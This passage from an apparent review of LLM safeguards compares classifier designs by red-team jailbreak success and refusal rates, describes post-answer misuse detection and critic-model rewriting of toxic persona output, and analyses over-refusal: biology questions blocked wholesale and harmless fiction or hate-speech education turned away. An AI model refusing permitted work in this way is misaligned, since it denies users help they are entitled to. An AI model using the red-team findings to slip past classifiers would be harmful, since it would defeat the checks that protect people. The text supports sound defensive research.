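|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate checks on prompt and answer | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in stages | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

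The final system clearly costs less, but its gain in security is less certain because the evidence rests on a single discovered weakness. At the older system's rate, testers would have found about four weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, but by chance they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The guarded models and some test conditions also changed between systems. Still, the cheaper design is not obviously weaker, and no tester found an attack that worked on all eight questions.

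The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic cites an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the older system that Cunningham and colleagues built for their own comparison refused only 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The 0.05% covers all refused traffic, some of which was presumably harmful, so the rate of mistaken refusals may be lower.

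These experiments don't show how well such a classifier would handle toxic speech, where the harm depends much more on context.

A broader method looks for misuse after the model has answered. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude rate the safety of each conversation just after it replies. On Claude Fable 5, these ratings flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The check takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. It comes too late to withhold a harmful answer, but it can alert the company to an account that is trying one jailbreak after another.

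### Rewriting answers from hostile personas

Most of these defences are meant to stop models from giving dangerous help, but Liu and colleagues tested one against toxic output. From about 369,000 prompts, they took the 1,000 that had produced Qwen's most toxic answers and reran them with the same personas and target groups. This time a second model, either another copy of Qwen or Baidu's Ernie, checked each answer for harmful or offensive content and, if necessary, sent it back with comments, up to three times.

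Median toxicity fell from between 0.6 and 0.8 to between 0.1 and 0.3. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because the researchers had selected the worst answers from a very large number. A typical answer from Qwen with a persona scored far lower than these, so asking again would have produced milder text. The researchers did not include asking again as a control.

The paper's main text reports a larger reduction from Ernie than from the second copy of Qwen, but its appendix describes the two as comparable. Qwen's own checks usually took all three rounds, so a single answer required four drafts plus the checking. Liu and colleagues did not measure how many of the final answers were refusals or had dropped the persona. Either outcome would be fine for a customer-service bot, but not for a game that needs a foul-mouthed villain.

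### The price in harmless requests refused

Even a small error rate matters when most requests are harmless. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 78% of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would flag 780 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones. That may be acceptable if other software or people review the flagged conversations, but the detector would be a poor basis for automatic refusals.

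A company can also choose to accept many false positives. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results. In August 2026 the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85% in its tests. Professional research in areas such as virology and toxicology stayed blocked. A less capable model, Claude Opus 5, answered the blocked requests, which inconvenienced users less than an outright refusal. Such progress may not be steady. An Anthropic spokesperson, discussing a different set of safeguards, told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company adjusted its classifiers to new threats.

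Safeguards are especially likely to block legitimate discussion of hate speech, because it has to mention the groups that hate speech targets and sometimes the words it uses. The models that Liu and colleagues tested already refused most often when a request named such a group. A safeguard that does the same could turn away a teacher who wants to explain a slur's history, or a member of a targeted group who asks how to respond to abuse. Classifiers trained on older toxicity data may make the problem worse if they share Perspective API's biases.

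A reminder to refuse harmful requests in any fictional setting is useful only if the model can distinguish a scene in which a character threatens someone from a scene that contains usable instructions. A keyword filter can't make that distinction. The one that Niloy and Rahaman tested looks for phrases typical of role-play, which harmless games and stories may also use. Over-refusal tests could show whether a defence blocks harmless fiction, but Dang and colleagues report one refusal rate for each set of harmless questions, with no separate figure for fiction or hate speech. A defence could therefore lower the average refusal rate while refusing more requests from novelists.
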